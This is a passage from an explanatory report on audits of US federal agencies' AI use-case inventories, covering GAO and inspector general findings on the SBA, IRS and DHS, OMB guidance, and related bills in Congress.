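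Even when agencies submitted newer inventories, GAO found problems. In November 2023, Homeland Security asked GAO to close its inventory recommendation, saying its 2023 list contained all the required information. The department submitted that list in March 2024, and GAO found gaps in it. Veterans Affairs had made a similar request, and its 2023 inventory was also incomplete. These results are more worrying than the original ones because they were no longer the departments' first attempts.

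Changes in the rules made the recommendations harder to close. Under each inventory recommendation, the agency is supposed to follow the instructions it has received, and OMB issued new reporting guidance in 2024 and 2025. Transportation submitted an inventory in May 2024, but GAO kept the recommendation open because the department had used a previous year's instructions. State and the Treasury said that summer that they would update their inventories to match OMB's new guidance. Energy had promised a corrected inventory by March 1, 2024, but that month it moved the date to the end of the year, citing OMB's revised instructions. The recommendation was still open in July 2025.

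## What have audits since 2024 found, and how has Congress responded?

In 2023, GAO accepted the Small Business Administration's report that it had no AI to list, which helped place the agency among the ten that met every requirement. In its audit of May 4, 2026, GAO found that the report was wrong because the SBA had used a machine-learning tool since 2021. The agency did not publish an AI inventory until March 2026.

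### The Small Business Administration

This audit is the most direct test so far of compliance with the Advancing American AI Act. Between September 2024 and May 2026, GAO reviewed the SBA's policies, interviewed its officials and examined an internal list of its AI. GAO compared what it found with the Act, OMB's instructions, and federal standards on how agencies should assign and document responsibilities.

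The SBA used the unreported tool for the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent businesses money to keep paying their staff during the pandemic. The tool used historical data to estimate the risk of fraud in loan forgiveness applications, and automatically cleared those it rated low risk. GAO's findings support the Stanford researchers' decision to count the SBA as noncompliant.

SBA officials gave GAO a different account of each period:

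| Inventory year | What the SBA published | What officials told GAO |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | No list of AI uses | They believed they had nothing to report, but had looked for AI only in the Office of the Chief Information Officer |
| 2024 | No list, although the SBA's website promised one by December 2024 | They could not explain why |
| 2025 | Seven uses, on March 12, 2026, six weeks late | All seven were at an early stage and had no end users yet |

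The SBA's failure in 2024 is the hardest to excuse, because by then it had a form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency and an internal list of 21 of them. But it did not publish the list, and officials did not know whether anyone had sent it to OMB. The staff responsible had left without documenting their procedures or main decisions. In February 2026, officials were still working out who should take over the job.

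Only the SBA's missing inventories for 2023 and 2024 are evidence of noncompliance with the Act, because the earlier gaps predate the law. GAO's conclusion that the SBA had "not consistently met requirements" is mild, given that the agency published no inventory until 2026.

Even the SBA's 2025 inventory may be incomplete. The agency paused all its AI in March 2025 to review it against new executive orders and priorities. Officials said that by then the SBA had decommissioned, paused or never deployed each of the 21 uses on its 2024 list. OMB requires agencies to report uses they retired within the past year, yet GAO describes the new inventory as seven uses that began in 2025. GAO does not say when the SBA retired the older uses, so possibly none of them still had to be listed.

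GAO recommended that the SBA's chief information officer write procedures for the inventory, assign responsibility for each part of the work, and document key decisions. The SBA agreed. The recommendation addresses the causes GAO found, since written procedures would have remained after the staff left.

The SBA's inspector general examined the agency's progress a few months later. Bracken reported in September 2026 that the office had found a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the inventory. The SBA had failed to list a tool with the same purpose five years earlier. Bracken links the pilot to a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with Palantir, a data analysis company, in January 2026. Agencies must also list AI that they are still developing or buying, so even if the pilot began only then, that would not necessarily exempt it from the 2025 inventory.

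The inspector general and SBA managers also disagreed about whether the pilot was high-impact. The inspector general believed it was, because the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The managers could be right that it was not if a flag only prompts staff to investigate and is not a principal basis for any decision. But the SBA had no established process for identifying high-impact uses, so the managers' judgment is hard to rely on.

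Accounts also differ on who was overseeing the SBA's AI. In April 2026, SBA officials told GAO that an "AI Governance Council" was helping to run small pilot projects. In September, the inspector general found that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board or finished the board's charter. The council and the board may be different bodies, but if they are the same, officials gave GAO too favorable a picture.

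The inspector general made six recommendations, and the SBA accepted them all. One was for a process to collect AI uses from across the agency. It overlaps with what GAO had recommended in May, so the SBA had probably not finished that work by September.

### Why central offices got a perfect score

In a September 2024 audit, GAO found that the responsible offices had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it examined from EO 14110, President Biden's order on AI safety. The 2023 audit had a much worse result, but it tested very different things, so the difference may not reflect an improvement.

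GAO chose 13 of the order's more than 100 requirements. It picked ones that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and called for a clear product. All 13 applied to central bodies, such as OMB, the White House science office, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, and none required an ordinary department to list its own AI.

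Some of the tasks were also easy. The White House had to set up a council and a task force, and two other requirements only obliged an office to consider something. The Technology Modernization Board, which helps choose government technology projects to fund, had to consider giving priority to AI. Officials said it did so by discussing the idea at two meetings in November 2023.

GAO also did not consider lateness in its rating. The General Services Administration had until January 2024 to publish a framework for prioritizing new technologies in security reviews of cloud services. It published the framework on June 27, and GAO still rated the requirement as fully implemented.

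Only one of the 13 requirements concerned inventories, and it was for OMB to issue reporting instructions. GAO rated it as fully implemented because OMB had issued instructions in early 2023, months before the order, and a draft update in March 2024, which it was still finalizing. GAO did not check whether agencies had followed any of these instructions, so the perfect score is almost no evidence about the quality of inventories. It does suggest that central offices can act quickly on an order while the president who signed it is still in office.

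GAO's next government-wide publication on the subject, a September 2025 report, lists 94 current AI requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. It gives the responsible office and any deadline for each one, but does not assess whether anyone has met them. The 15 duties it lists for OMB include Section 7225.

### The IRS

Audits of individual agencies are more informative about inventories. Auditors have examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) three times since 2024. The IRS is part of the Treasury, whose published inventory includes the IRS's AI uses.

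The first audit came from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the independent office that oversees the IRS. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) examined how the IRS was meeting the AI inventory requirement in EO 13960. In July 2023, the IRS gave the auditors a list of 33 AI projects, 16 of which the auditors concluded were not AI. In February 2024, it gave them a list of 68 projects. The auditors received several conflicting lists and could not independently establish what AI the agency had.

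TIGTA blamed changing guidance and the IRS's efforts to interpret it. It made two recommendations, one about employees' access to outside generative AI websites and the other that the IRS speed up its new governance structure. It did not recommend that the IRS correct the inventory.

In its March 2026 audit, GAO looked more closely at the inventory itself. It checked the IRS's internal list from June 2025 for blank fields and inconsistent dates, then searched documents and interviewed officials to find AI missing from the list. GAO judged the results against federal law, an executive order, OMB guidance and the agency's own policy, which is a broader standard than the Act alone. The searches and interviews can find unlisted uses that GAO's 2023 audit could not.

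The IRS's internal list of AI uses had 126 active entries, more than a quarter of which lacked information on how the AI would benefit the agency. The list also omitted several AI tools that, according to IRS officials, contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. The Act's exception for sensitive law enforcement information does little to justify omitting these tools from an internal list that already included other sensitive uses.

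Other uses were added to the inventory very late. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a system to identify employees and other users who might be insider threats, but it did not add the system to the inventory until June 2025. Officials said the rules on what to include had changed and took time to explain within the agency.

In December 2024, the IRS also published only 49 of the 107 AI uses on its internal inventory. GAO did not treat this gap as a violation, since the rules let agencies keep some uses out of the public version.

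Staff cuts could make the inventory worse. In 2025, the IRS research and analytics unit, which compiles it, lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. GAO made eight recommendations, including a thorough quality check of inventory entries, clearer internal communication about what to report, and a plan to fill skills gaps. The IRS agreed with all of them.

In its second audit, TIGTA examined whether the IRS was managing the risks of high-impact AI. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reported that the auditors reviewed records for five uses. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but four of the five uses had no documents about testing. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency, but the finding shows why an inventory entry stating that an agency tested its AI is weak evidence,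 because the agency may have no record to support it.

The IRS agreed to follow OMB's risk rules and said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026. In memo M-25-21, OMB had given agencies until April 2026 to put the required risk practices in place.

### The Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security had a related problem. It reviewed entries before adding them to its AI inventory but did not check whether they were AI. In February 2024, GAO reviewed the department's AI for cybersecurity, using EO 13960 as the standard for the inventory. The department had listed two cybersecurity uses, and its officials told GAO that one of them was not AI.

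The other use was a tool that detects personal information so that the department does not share it unnecessarily. GAO assessed the tool against 11 practices from its guide to responsible AI and found that the department had fully adopted four. The department had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether they were reliable. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO's web page for the audit lists every one as open.

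The department's inspector general examined AI governance more widely in a January 2025 audit. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and assessing its sub-agencies' AI uses, but found 20 areas for improvement. The department had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data in its required AI reports, according to the audit as quoted by Biometric Update. GAO had found a similar problem a year earlier, but the inspector general's finding applied to the whole department.

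EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that an inspector general's audit also found 66 uses on the department's internal list that the department had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification. The article does not identify the audit, so the figure warrants some caution. The department may have had good reasons to withhold many of these uses, but nobody could check them without a written justification.

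EconoTimes reports that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in the department's newest inventory, after finding gaps in the earlier ones. If GAO closed its 2023 recommendation to the department as a result, the July 2025 count of four completed recommendations is out of date.

A complete entry can still reveal very little. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to check people's faces and fingerprints against government databases. The Department of Homeland Security lists the app as high-impact. On monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but it gave no results or error rates. OMB's form does not require them, so this is more a weakness in the rules than a failure to comply.

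### More reported uses, but not necessarily better reporting

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 70 percent more than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Agencies are certainly using more AI, but the totals also rise when agencies find and report older uses.

This effect was large at the IRS, which reported 10 AI uses in August 2022 and had 126 on its internal list by June 2025. Forty-three of the uses it later identified had begun before August 2022 but were not added to the internal list until 2023 or later. The IRS did start many new projects in those years, but the two totals make the growth look faster than it was. Changes in the reporting rules can also raise or lower the count. For example, agencies had to include every regression model (a common statistical technique), however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

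The Small Business Administration's published count of AI uses rose from zero for 2024 to seven for 2025, while its use of AI was falling. It had 21 uses on its internal list in 2024 and paused its AI in 2025. A higher government-wide total therefore does not show that agencies are reporting everything they should.

Auditors may also have less capacity to find what is missing. Research by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government, found that the average inspector general's office at a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024 (cited in Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*).

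### What Congress has done

Members of Congress have had the most effect so far by asking for audits. GAO addressed its SBA report to Nydia Velázquez, the senior Democrat on the House Small Business Committee, and Hillary Scholten, the senior Democrat on one of its subcommittees. It addressed the IRS report to two other House Democrats, Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez. As the minority party, Democrats could not control what committees investigated, but they could still ask GAO to audit agencies.

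The SBA audit also prompted a bill, H.R. 8664, that would order the agency to carry out GAO's recommendation. The SBA has already agreed to do so, but the agencies that accepted GAO's 2023 recommendations had carried out almost none of them by July 2025, so Congress has reason not to rely on that agreement. Another legal duty may not be enough either unless Congress keeps checking, since the SBA failed to publish inventories even when the law required them.

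H.R. 8881 would require the SBA to report on its use of AI every year, which would allow regular checks. Bracken writes that the House Small Business Committee advanced such a bill in May 2026, the same month GAO published its audit. A yearly report would be most useful if the committee compared it with the public inventory, because differences could reveal missing uses.

In 2024, Congress considered two bills that would have set broader rules for how agencies across the government manage AI: H.R. 7532, the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, and S. 4495, the PREPARED for AI Act. Committees approved both bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

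Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The two SBA bills cover only the SBA, so even if they passed, they would not extend the government-wide inventory requirement, which expires around the end of 2027.
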